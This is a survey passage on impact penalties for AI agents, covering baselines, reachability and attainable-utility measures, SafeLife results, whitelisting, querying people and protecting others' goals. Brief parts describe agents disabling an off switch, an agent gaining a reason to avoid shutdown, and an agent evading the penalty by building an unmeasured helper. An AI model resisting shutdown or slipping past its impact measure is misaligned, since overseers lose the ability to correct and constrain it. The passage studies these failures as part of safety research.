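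Rollouts do not solve every case. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 5 points. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation. Closing the door afterwards does not recover the points, and leaving it open is now the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. With inaction from the start, the agent is compared with one that stayed at home with the vase intact, so it loses 5 points if the vase breaks and can avoid the loss by closing the door.

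| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away (interference) | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back to break (offsetting) | Closes the door |
| Inaction from the previous step | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open (missed delayed effect) |

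No baseline in the table works in all three cases. According to Lindner and colleagues, closing the door undoes something the agent did on the way to its goal, while putting the vase back undoes the result the task was meant to achieve. A good baseline would allow the first kind of undoing and prevent the second, but neither inaction baseline distinguishes them.

Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring changes against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and continuing to reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete, so that it loses more reward by undoing the task than it gains by reducing the penalty. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this might also lead the agent to ignore harm that comes with those states. Some tasks also have no point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a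 reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, which maps what causes what, and forbidding the agent to interfere with any effect of reaching the goal. This works for tasks with a definite goal, if someone can supply the graph.

### Measuring the deviation

The designer also has to decide how to compare the current state with the baseline. One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability and show that it doesn't reflect the size of the damage. An agent that breaks one vase can never return to a world with that vase, so it gets the maximum penalty of 1, and breaking another ninety-nine vases adds nothing to the penalty.

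Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over every state the agent might want to reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible states and the sum is over all states *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it cannot. The measure is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. In a discounted version, *R* also falls as the agent takes longer to get from *x* to *s*, so a change that only makes some states slower to reach still adds a small penalty.

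Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, the agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the highest total it could earn after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is how much these totals change compared with doing nothing, divided by what they would add up to if the agent did nothing:

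*d* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)

The measure is used because designers may have written the wrong reward and may want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals has probably kept its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not among them. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, which has drawbacks.

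A world with four states shows how the two measures differ. An agent is either at the start or at the goal, and a vase is either whole or broken. The agent begins at the start with the vase whole. In one step, it can stay put or go to the goal, either round the vase or through it, which breaks it. The agent can always return to the start, and it can break the vase later, but nobody can mend the vase.

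| State | Reachable after staying put | Reachable after going round | Reachable after going through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the goal, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the start, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the goal, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relative reachability gives (0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0 for going round and (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 for going through.

For attainable utility, suppose there are two auxiliary goals. One gives 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is at the goal. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so earning a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent stays where it is for a step, it can still go to the goal on the next one, so the second auxiliary goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

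| Auxiliary goal | Stay put | Go round | Go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent at the goal | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total change from staying put | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Penalty (change divided by 19) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both measures favour going round over going through, though attainable utility still gives going round a small penalty because it moves the agent closer to something that an auxiliary goal rewards. The result also depends on which auxiliary goals are used. If the second goal were the only one, both routes would receive the same penalty.

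### Tests in small grid worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a room in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. If it takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is stuck for good. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner. Two leading learning algorithms of the time learned to earn a high reward regardless of whether the box could be moved again.

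Krakovna and colleagues then combined each baseline with each deviation measure in the sushi, vase and box rooms, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away when the baseline was the starting state, but not with the other baselines. Agents using unreachability pushed the box into the corner with every baseline, because moving it in either direction brought the maximum penalty. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility passed all three tests with stepwise inaction. So did agents using the undiscounted version of relative reachability with inaction from the start, provided it counted only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version does not penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

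For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on the hidden measure. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. The tests therefore show that some combinations can work at a well-chosen weight, but not that a designer would find that weight without the hidden measure.

Turner and colleagues held the weight at 0.67 for their main method and tested it in five rooms with 30 random auxiliary rewards. Besides the box and the vase on a belt, the rooms contained a person walking across the agent's path, an off switch the agent could disable, and a pallet on its way to a person. They also removed the method's features one at a time.

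| Version | Box | Person in the path | Off switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
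| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The result in the last row is due more to the baseline and to counting only losses than to reachability itself. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if combined with their other design choices. Every version in the table except the one with no penalty could simulate the room perfectly. A version that learned from experience, without simulation, failed the off-switch test because most of the effect of disabling the switch comes later.

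Random rewards worked surprisingly well. About five were enough in the box room, which supports the idea that damage tends to hinder many goals at once. The same experiments produced an inaction trap. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn anything for any auxiliary goal. All the *Q* values fall to 0, and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. Since the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the net reward for finishing is 1 − μ, where μ is the penalty's weight. The agent therefore never finishes if μ is above 1.

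Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 tests showed that these measures are hard to apply to larger worlds. Their method rewards an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, leaving out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When actions have predictable results, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested it in rooms where an agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes get stuck. With two boxes, agents without the method trapped both, and agents with an exact version of it trapped none. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. Agents that used a neural network to estimate the values trapped an average of 0.53 boxes in the two-box room and 1.04 in the three-box room, where agents without the method trapped all three.

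### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test with randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns stand in the way and have no effect on its reward, but the agent can destroy them or make them spread chaotically by walking next to them.

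SafeLife scores side effects by comparing two futures, as Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. The program runs the level for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, then runs the original level for the same total time without the agent. It averages where the green cells are in each future and works out how much moving it would take to turn one average into the other. The score is this amount divided by the number of green cells in the future without the agent. In one example, an agent's careless move destroys four of seven green cells, for a score of 4/7, whereas destroying all seven would score 1.

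Burden and colleagues measured agents trained only for the task, and greater skill at the task did not reliably reduce side effects. With one common learning algorithm, the share of levels that agents passed rose from 4% to 30% as training went from 5 million to 30 million steps, but the side-effect score barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.25. With another, the pass rate rose only from 68% to 71%, while the side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Agents that acted at random had a side-effect score of 0.69.

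Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The levels have billions of possible states, so a random reward for each state would have been impossible to learn. Instead, they trained a neural network to compress each view of the level into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps to train this network, then spent a million steps learning to maximise the auxiliary reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps of a standard run, it trained on the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

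The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% as large |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as large |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as large |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% as large | 39% as large |

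A cruder penalty, which counted roughly how many cells differed from the starting state, caused even fewer side effects on two tasks where little changed by itself, but it reduced the reward. Where cells appeared at random, the agent usually received no reward and wandered about. We would expect this from the sushi example, because a starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not cause.

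These are good results for a penalty that uses no information about green cells, but they varied a lot. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on the levels used for training. When they raised the final weight to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

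Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a less encouraging sweep of penalty weights. For the task of building patterns while other cells appear at random, it scores each agent as follows:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing earns no reward, uses all 1,000 steps and causes no side effects, so it scores 0. Every trained agent in the sweep scored below 0. Some earned a fairly high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both. The formula penalises side effects so heavily that a side-effect score of 0.375 cancels the 75 points an agent gets for earning the full reward on the last step.

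This does not contradict Turner and colleagues, who found an improvement on the same task over an agent with no penalty. A penalised agent can do much less damage than an unpenalised one and still do more harm than good by this formula. How bad the sweep looks therefore depends on whether 200 is the right weight for side effects.

On an easier task, removing patterns, the agents scored above 0, but no penalty weight balanced performance and side effects well. Below about 0.35, changing the weight made little difference. Above that, performance dropped first, and side effects fell only after the agents had given up on the task. On a third task, finding the exit, agents did not learn at any weight to walk through sturdy yellow patterns instead of fragile green ones. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's step-by-step impact signal to train a separate safety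 agent, which was meant to carry over to new tasks.

The abrupt change at 0.35 matters for how designers choose a weight. Turner and colleagues (2019) suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps might jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The greenhouse example leaves more room for error. A grower who starts at 1 and lowers μ by 0.1 at a time will see the system use ladybirds from 0.8, but one who halves μ each time will see this only at 0.5, before the system sprays at 0.25.

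### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats looks harmless by comparison. Inaction from the start has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Lindner and colleagues describe a further problem with rollouts. If a robot plans to jump and land safely, a rollout that assumes it does nothing after the jump will show it crashing to the ground.

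One reply is to replace inaction with a default that experts know to be safe, such as staying in lane. Someone then has to design a default for each job, much as Richens and colleagues' measure of harm required a default action. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply instead that a baseline does not have to be safe, because its purpose is to exclude from the penalty bad outcomes that would have happened without the agent. This is reasonable for a customer eating sushi, but less convincing for a driver, whose job is to prevent the crash that inaction would cause.

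### When small actions have large effects

In some environments, tiny causes have large and unpredictable effects. A robot that crosses a field disturbs the air, and weeks later the weather may differ from what it would have been. A penalty that compares in detail what happens with and without an action would count every action as a major change. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavily weighted penalty would then stop the agent from acting, while a lightly weighted one would fail to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for more capable agents, because they can foresee more of the consequences.

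The designer could describe the world more coarsely, for example by recording total rainfall instead of each shower. But some differences would still show up, and an advanced system might develop its own finer description. Another proposal is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain next Tuesday whether or not the robot crosses the field. Crossing may affect whether it rains, but it does not change the chance, so the deviation is 0. If the robot seeded the clouds and raised the chance to 80%, the deviation would be large. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had implemented this when they wrote. SafeLife's score does something related by averaging over 1,000 steps, but this is possible only because the program can replay the world without the agent.

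Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that real systems cannot meet that condition because they can observe only part of the world and errors in a simulation grow with each step. This problem is worst for inaction from the start, since the simulation has to run from the beginning of the task. They also object that an agent has to learn its auxiliary values before the penalty works. If it learns them in a laboratory, they may be wrong outside it, and if it learns them in the real world, it may do damage in the meantime. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their SafeLife paper that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, and few learning systems of any kind could meet their demand for guarantees before first use.

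### Helpers that escape the measure

An agent might also evade an impact penalty by building a helper, a second machine or program that makes the changes for it. A stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing for one step. Once the helper is running, it carries on in either case, so its effects cancel out of the comparison. The penalty applies only to the step in which the agent switches the helper on.

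Long rollouts would penalise the agent at that step for the helper's future effects, if the simulation predicted them correctly. Using inaction from the start as the baseline would also count those effects, since there would be no helper without the agent, but it brings back the problem of offsetting. Neither remedy fully works for measures based on what the agent itself can reach or achieve, because a helper could change a great deal while keeping the agent's own options level, for instance by blocking the agent whenever its abilities grew. The gridworld agents could only move and push things, so those tests offer no evidence on how often a capable system would find such a plan.

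### From penalties to permissions

Work on language-model agents in 2026 also addresses side effects, but usually without an impact penalty. Kovalenko and Redchych mention relative reachability as related work, and observe that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language models by testing finished agents. Some systems also block actions that are hard to reverse. In Kovalenko and Redchych's training environment, each tool is labelled as read-only, correctable later, or irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, because the recipient may already have read it. The agent has to ask the user before any irreversible action. The labels provide by hand the information about reversibility that relative reachability tries to compute. Small models learned to ask before using familiar tools, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones.

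*Task Success Is Not Enough* replaces the baseline with a list of permitted changes. For each of its 201 office tasks, it specifies which messages, calendar events and support tickets the agent may alter, and counts any other change as a side effect. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one such change, and the rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. When a request was ambiguous, the agent was not allowed to change anything until it had asked the user what they meant, and agents broke this rule in 38.8% of runs.

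A list of permissions avoids two of the difficulties with baselines. Completing the task is permitted, so it does not count as a deviation, and no one has to simulate a world without the agent. But the benchmark measures side effects without training agents to avoid them, so it cannot show whether a penalty based on such a list would lead to inaction. Someone also has to write a list for every task, which is the work an impact penalty was supposed to save.

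## Specifying which things must be preserved

A designer who can name what must be preserved can penalise its loss directly, without a general measure of change. Suppose the grower still cannot measure the harvest but knows that the bees and plants matter. The system loses 1 point for each aphid left and μ points for each bee or plant lost. Releasing ladybirds removes no bees or plants, spraying kills 10 bees, and clearing the greenhouse removes all 110 bees and plants.

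| Action | Aphids left | Bees and plants lost | Score at μ = 0.1 | Score at μ = 1 | Score at μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ladybirds | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Spray | 2 | 10 | −3 | −12 | −1,002 |
| Clear the greenhouse | 0 | 110 | −11 | −110 | −11,000 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Ladybirds score highest at every μ above 0.2, because ten bees then count for more than the 2 extra aphids that ladybirds leave. There is no upper threshold above which doing nothing scores higher, because the system can control the aphids without losing anything on the grower's list. Under the impact penalty, which counted additions as well as losses, ladybirds scored highest only when μ was between 0.33 and 0.86. An upper threshold would return if the task unavoidably damaged something on the list. If releasing ladybirds led to the loss of one bee, for example, doing nothing would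 score highest at any μ above 36.

The grower's list has only two entries, but a home or office contains thousands of things someone might want to keep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to specify what to preserve without listing it all.

### Listing the permitted changes

One shortcut is to list the few changes a system may make and penalise all others. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed this in 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase* and called it whitelisting. The designer supplies a set of object types and examples, such as videos, of acceptable changes from one type to another. The agent estimates the probability that an object belongs to each type. If its action shifts probability from one type to another and that change is not on the list, it loses points in proportion to the shift. For example, if an agent is 95% sure that an object is an intact vase, and only 5% sure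 after knocking it over, it loses points for a shift of 0.9. Each entry on the list permits change in one direction only, so allowing the agent to mend a vase does not allow it to break one.

Turner tested the whitelist method in 100 random gridworlds, where agents earned a reward for reaching a square quickly. An ordinary learner broke over 80 vases, while the agent with a whitelist broke none as long as the simulated errors in recognising objects stayed at a reasonable level. The agent was given a suitable set of object types, so the result is weak evidence that the method works where nobody knows all the types in advance.

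According to Turner, gaps in the list make the agent miss opportunities but do not make it unsafe. In the greenhouse, whether this is true depends on the penalty weight, μ. Suppose the grower permits aphids to disappear but forgets to permit ladybirds to appear, so that releasing 6 ladybirds incurs a penalty of 6μ. At μ = 7, the system does nothing and misses an opportunity. At μ = 0.3, releasing ladybirds scores −5.8 and spraying scores −5, so the system sprays and kills the bees. With the complete list, it would have released ladybirds at both weights.

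Turner also describes several ways in which whitelisting fails:

- Some damage leaves an object's type unchanged. A magnet can erase a hard drive that still looks like a hard drive.
- The penalty discounts small shifts that may be noise, so an agent can escape it by doing damage slowly.
- An agent that stops seeing a tiled floor as one object, and starts seeing many separate tiles, may no longer count removing a tile as a change.
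- The agent is clingy, and might lock objects away to stop other people from changing them.

Turner expected whitelisting to help with systems of the near future, but doubted that it would work for much more capable ones.

### Asking a person which changes are acceptable

An agent can also fill gaps in a list by asking a person. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out which questions are most useful. Their agent has a complete model of how its environment works and classes each feature of that environment as free to change, locked or unknown. It treats an unknown feature as locked until the person says otherwise.

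To avoid pointless questions, the agent works out the best plan for each possible combination of answers and asks only about features that at least one of these plans would change. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and several doors. It never asks about the third box, because none of the best plans would move it.

The agent may ask one question about a fixed number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the agent does than it would have done after the best question of the same size. For example, suppose a robot knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. A second takes 12 minutes but dirties a carpet. A third takes 8 minutes, but the robot has to move a box and leave a door open. The robot may ask about two of these three changes.

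| What the person would allow | Minutes after asking about the carpet and the box (or door) | Minutes after asking about the box and the door | Minutes after the best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpet, but not both the box and the door | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| The box and the door, but not the carpet | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| All three | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Anything else | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The robot asks about the box and the door, because its regret can then reach only 20 − 12 = 8 minutes. If it asked about the carpet, its regret could reach 20 − 8 = 12 minutes, which is no better than asking nothing.

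This rule ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose the person is 90% likely to allow a dirty carpet and, independently, 10% likely to allow each of the other changes. Asking about the carpet would save 7.2 minutes on average, while asking about the box and the door would save 0.12 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of 10 carpets in a 6-by-6 grid. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and did so faster. A simpler greedy method often did as well on short questions. The gap was widest when the agent could ask about 4 carpets and all 10 were relevant.

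The method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. The later paper *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers an agent that starts without one. The agent knows how likely each feature is to be free, and it aims to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or shows that none exists.

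Suppose one plan changes features A and B, and another changes A and C. The person is 50% likely to allow a change to A, and 60% likely to allow each of B and C. An agent that starts with the likelier features, B and C, asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with A instead, a refusal rules out both plans. If the person allows A, the agent asks about B, and 40% of the time it then asks about C. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

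Finding the best order of questions exactly takes too long in large problems, so the agent scores each feature by the share of plans a refusal would rule out and the share of obstacles a permission would remove, each weighted by its probability. Refusing A rules out both plans. Allowing A removes one of two possible obstacles, since the plans are blocked if A is locked or if B and C both are. A therefore scores 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. B and C each score 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the agent asks about A first. In random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, an agent using this rule asked close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question.

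Both sets of tests used simulated answers, and real people may not foresee the consequences of a change. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door can let the cat escape. If the agent's model does not include the cat, the agent will ask only about the door, and the person may agree without thinking of the cat.

### Inferring preferences from what people have already arranged

An agent can learn some of what it must preserve from its surroundings. Shah and colleagues observed that a vase may be intact because people have been walking around it, and they developed a method based on this idea. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe the method as inferring people's preferences from the initial state, before the agent acts, on the assumption that people have arranged the environment to suit themselves.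 Nobody has to write a list or answer questions, but the agent needs a model of what people could have done and of how the place would look if they had not cared.

Suppose an agent starts with even odds that people want a vase kept intact, then sees that it is still whole after people have walked past it 20 times. If they did not care about the vase and broke it on one pass in ten, it would survive with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they cared, it would almost certainly survive. The agent should now be 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%, sure that people want the vase intact. If nobody had needed to walk near the vase, it would be whole either way and the agent would learn nothing.

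The inference can also go wrong when people put up with something they dislike. The greenhouse contains 40 aphids as well as 10 bees. An agent that overestimated how easily the grower could have removed the aphids might conclude that the grower wanted to keep them as well as the bees. Something new, such as a parcel that arrived this morning, gives the agent little history to learn from. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that the method does not distinguish mild side effects from severe ones.

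### Learning a penalty and limiting what it costs the task

Saisubramanian and colleagues' method is for systems already in use, whose designers did not foresee the damage. The agent first collects feedback about which actions do harm. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on. Finally, it makes a new plan that accounts for these penalties.

The plan puts the task first, whereas Alcaraz's agents put avoiding violations first. If *T*\* is the highest task reward the agent can expect, the agent picks the policy with the lowest predicted penalty among those that earn at least *T*\* − δ. The slack, δ, is the most task reward the user will give up to avoid side effects.

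To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, the agent solves the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones. The slack is the difference between the two results. In the greenhouse, if the task is to leave as few aphids as possible, clearing gives the best result, 0 aphids. Without the actions that destroy bees or plants, the best option is ladybirds, which leave 4 aphids, so the slack is 4. With a slack of 2 or 3 the agent would spray, and with less than 2 it would clear the greenhouse. A slack above 4 does no harm here, because the method settles ties in favour of the task. In other cases, an agent with a large slack may do much worse at the task for a tiny reduction in damage.

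The agent can learn from several kinds of feedback, each with its own weakness.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects single actions in randomly chosen situations | Does not show how serious the damage is |
| Correction | Watches the agent and replaces its bad actions | Requires constant attention |
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task a few times | Teaches nothing about situations that the person never enters |

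Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these methods on 15-by-15 grids. In one task, an agent pushed a box across a floor with some easily damaged surfaces. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving through puddles too fast. The agent needed the least feedback when it learned from corrections. Approvals reduced the damage substantially after 500 questions, provided the simulated person rejected mild as well as severe harm. Demonstrations helped, but adding more did not always reduce the damage further, partly because the agent treated any departure from the demonstrated action as harmful. The slack needed to avoid all damage was typically no more than 15% of the cost of the task.

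These tasks made learning easy. In the box task, the agent only had to learn from whether it was pushing the box and what surface it was on. When the researchers hid the surface, the agent could not distinguish a rug from bare floor and avoided less damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues also acknowledge in their survey that the method does not suit safety-critical harm, because it prioritises completing the task over avoiding harm.

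Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug, than to teach the agent. In a procedure that Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping, the agent shows a person samples of its planned behaviour. The person then tries the change whose expected reduction in damage most outweighs the effort of making it, and the agent plans again. If the agent can no longer do its task well enough, or the damage does not fall, the person undoes the change. This can prevent damage that the agent has no way to detect, but only if the person can predict what the agent will do.

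### Protecting what others are trying to do

People often want to keep something because they plan to use it, so Sheila McIlraith's research group at the University of Toronto has studied how a system can protect those plans directly. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of harm to another agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. A goal side effect makes it impossible for the other agent to reach a goal it could have reached before. A policy side effect stops the other agent's existing plan from working, even if a different plan would still succeed.

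The designer lists the agents who might act next, their possible goals or plans, and a weight for each. The system then looks for a way to do its own task that blocks the smallest weighted total of those goals or plans. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals will not enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight to a factory, it blocks all three goals of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can also clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, it blocks only one goal, though the raccoon has to find a new path to its fountain.

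Klassen and colleagues tested their planners on ten distinct problems, plus two copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added. The planners blocked the following totals across the ten distinct problems.

| What the planner minimised beside its task | Others' plans blocked, out of 52 | Others' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 6 |
| The number of facts changed | 33 | 4 |
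| Plans blocked | 11 | Not reported |
| Goals blocked | Not reported | 1 |

Changing as few facts as possible was a poor way to protect others. In one problem, it blocked a goal that remained achievable under ordinary planning. Protecting their plans or goals directly worked much better, but planning took at least ten times as long.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward for how well others can do from the state it leaves behind:

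total = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state)

Each *V* is one possible account of how much reward others could later earn, and *P*(*V*) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and others' reward count.

Tests in a simulated kitchen show a weakness in impact measures based only on the agent's own abilities. A tall agent that considers only what it could do next may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it. An agent without allergies may wipe away peanut traces but not disinfect the kitchen, which leaves a cook with a peanut allergy unable to work there. Agents that considered the next cook's abilities avoided both problems, but they knew exactly what that cook needed.

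Even a small weight on others can prevent a lot of harm. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes a test in which two agents share one key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, which spares the second a loss of 90. If the weight on its own reward (α₁) is 1, the first agent returns the key whenever the weight on the other's reward (α₂) is above 1/90 (about 0.011). When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the other go first. It then loses 8 more points and the other loses 8 fewer, so the total stays the same.

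Giving one person too much weight can harm another. In a different test, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the garden. The agent walks round the garden when the neighbour has a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, the agent is clingy again and gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third person to take a longer route as well.

Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic information about what others want, and warn that wrong information could make the agent harmful. They also point out that different people's rewards may not be on comparable scales. In some cases, the agent can avoid a penalty for the state it leaves behind by never finishing its task.

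Other agents may also need to know what has changed. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the idea of side effects to changes in what other agents know or believe. For example, if a robot moves a spanner to another drawer, the spanner's owner can still use it but won't know where to find it. They adapt an existing method to avoid some of these effects in certain cases.

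### Choosing a method

The choice depends largely on what information people can provide and which mistakes they can tolerate.

| Method | What people provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing permitted changes | Object types and examples of acceptable changes | Damage that leaves an object's type the same |
| Asking about features | Answers to a few questions, and a model of the environment | Features outside the model, and consequences the person does not foresee |
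| Inferring preferences from the initial state | No answers, but a model of how people could have acted | Things people value but have never had to protect |
| Learning a penalty | Approvals, corrections or demonstrations, and sometimes a slack | Situations unlike those in the feedback, and causes the agent cannot observe |
| Protecting others' plans | Likely goals or plans, and a weight for each | Goals nobody listed, and valued things that no plan requires |

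Every method depends on how the system represents its surroundings. Klassen and colleagues note that designers usually write planning models by hand for one task and often leave out the facts needed to describe side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that models learned from data could increase the risk of side effects but might also help reduce it.

A designer can combine the methods, for example by inferring a first list from the state of a room and asking about the uncertain entries. Learning from corrections is better suited to repairable damage, because the agent may do some of it before anyone steps in. It is safer to lock irreplaceable things until a person gives permission, even if the agent then has to leave its task unfinished.

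## Leaving room for benefits nobody listed

An impact penalty treats every change as a possible harm, but some changes that nobody asked for are improvements. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the system might find a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while it makes its product. It should do so, but an impact penalty discourages it because lowering carbon dioxide also departs from the baseline. Removing the gas adds nothing to the task reward, so with any positive penalty weight μ, the system scores higher by leaving the gas alone. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be rare, but argue that designers should not ignore them.

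Some researchers build this restraint into the goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, want a system that achieves something "while doing as little in the world as possible". By that standard, the system is right to leave the gas alone. Other cautious methods, such as inverse reward design, have the same drawback. There, a system treats its reward function as unreliable in situations it never met in training, so it avoids good new situations along with bad ones, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

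### Penalising all change or only losses

Krakovna and colleagues wrote their 2018 measure and Turner's as versions of one formula:

*d* = Σ *w*ₓ × *f*(*V*ₓ(baseline) − *V*ₓ(actual))

Each *x* is a source of value, such as a state the agent might reach or a goal it might pursue. *V*ₓ is how much of that value is available, and *w*ₓ is its weight. The function *f* determines which differences count. A two-way penalty uses the size of the difference, so it penalises gains and losses equally. A losses-only penalty replaces negative differences with zero, so it doesn't penalise gains. Relative reachability is losses-only and attainable utility preservation is two-way, but either could use the other's *f*.

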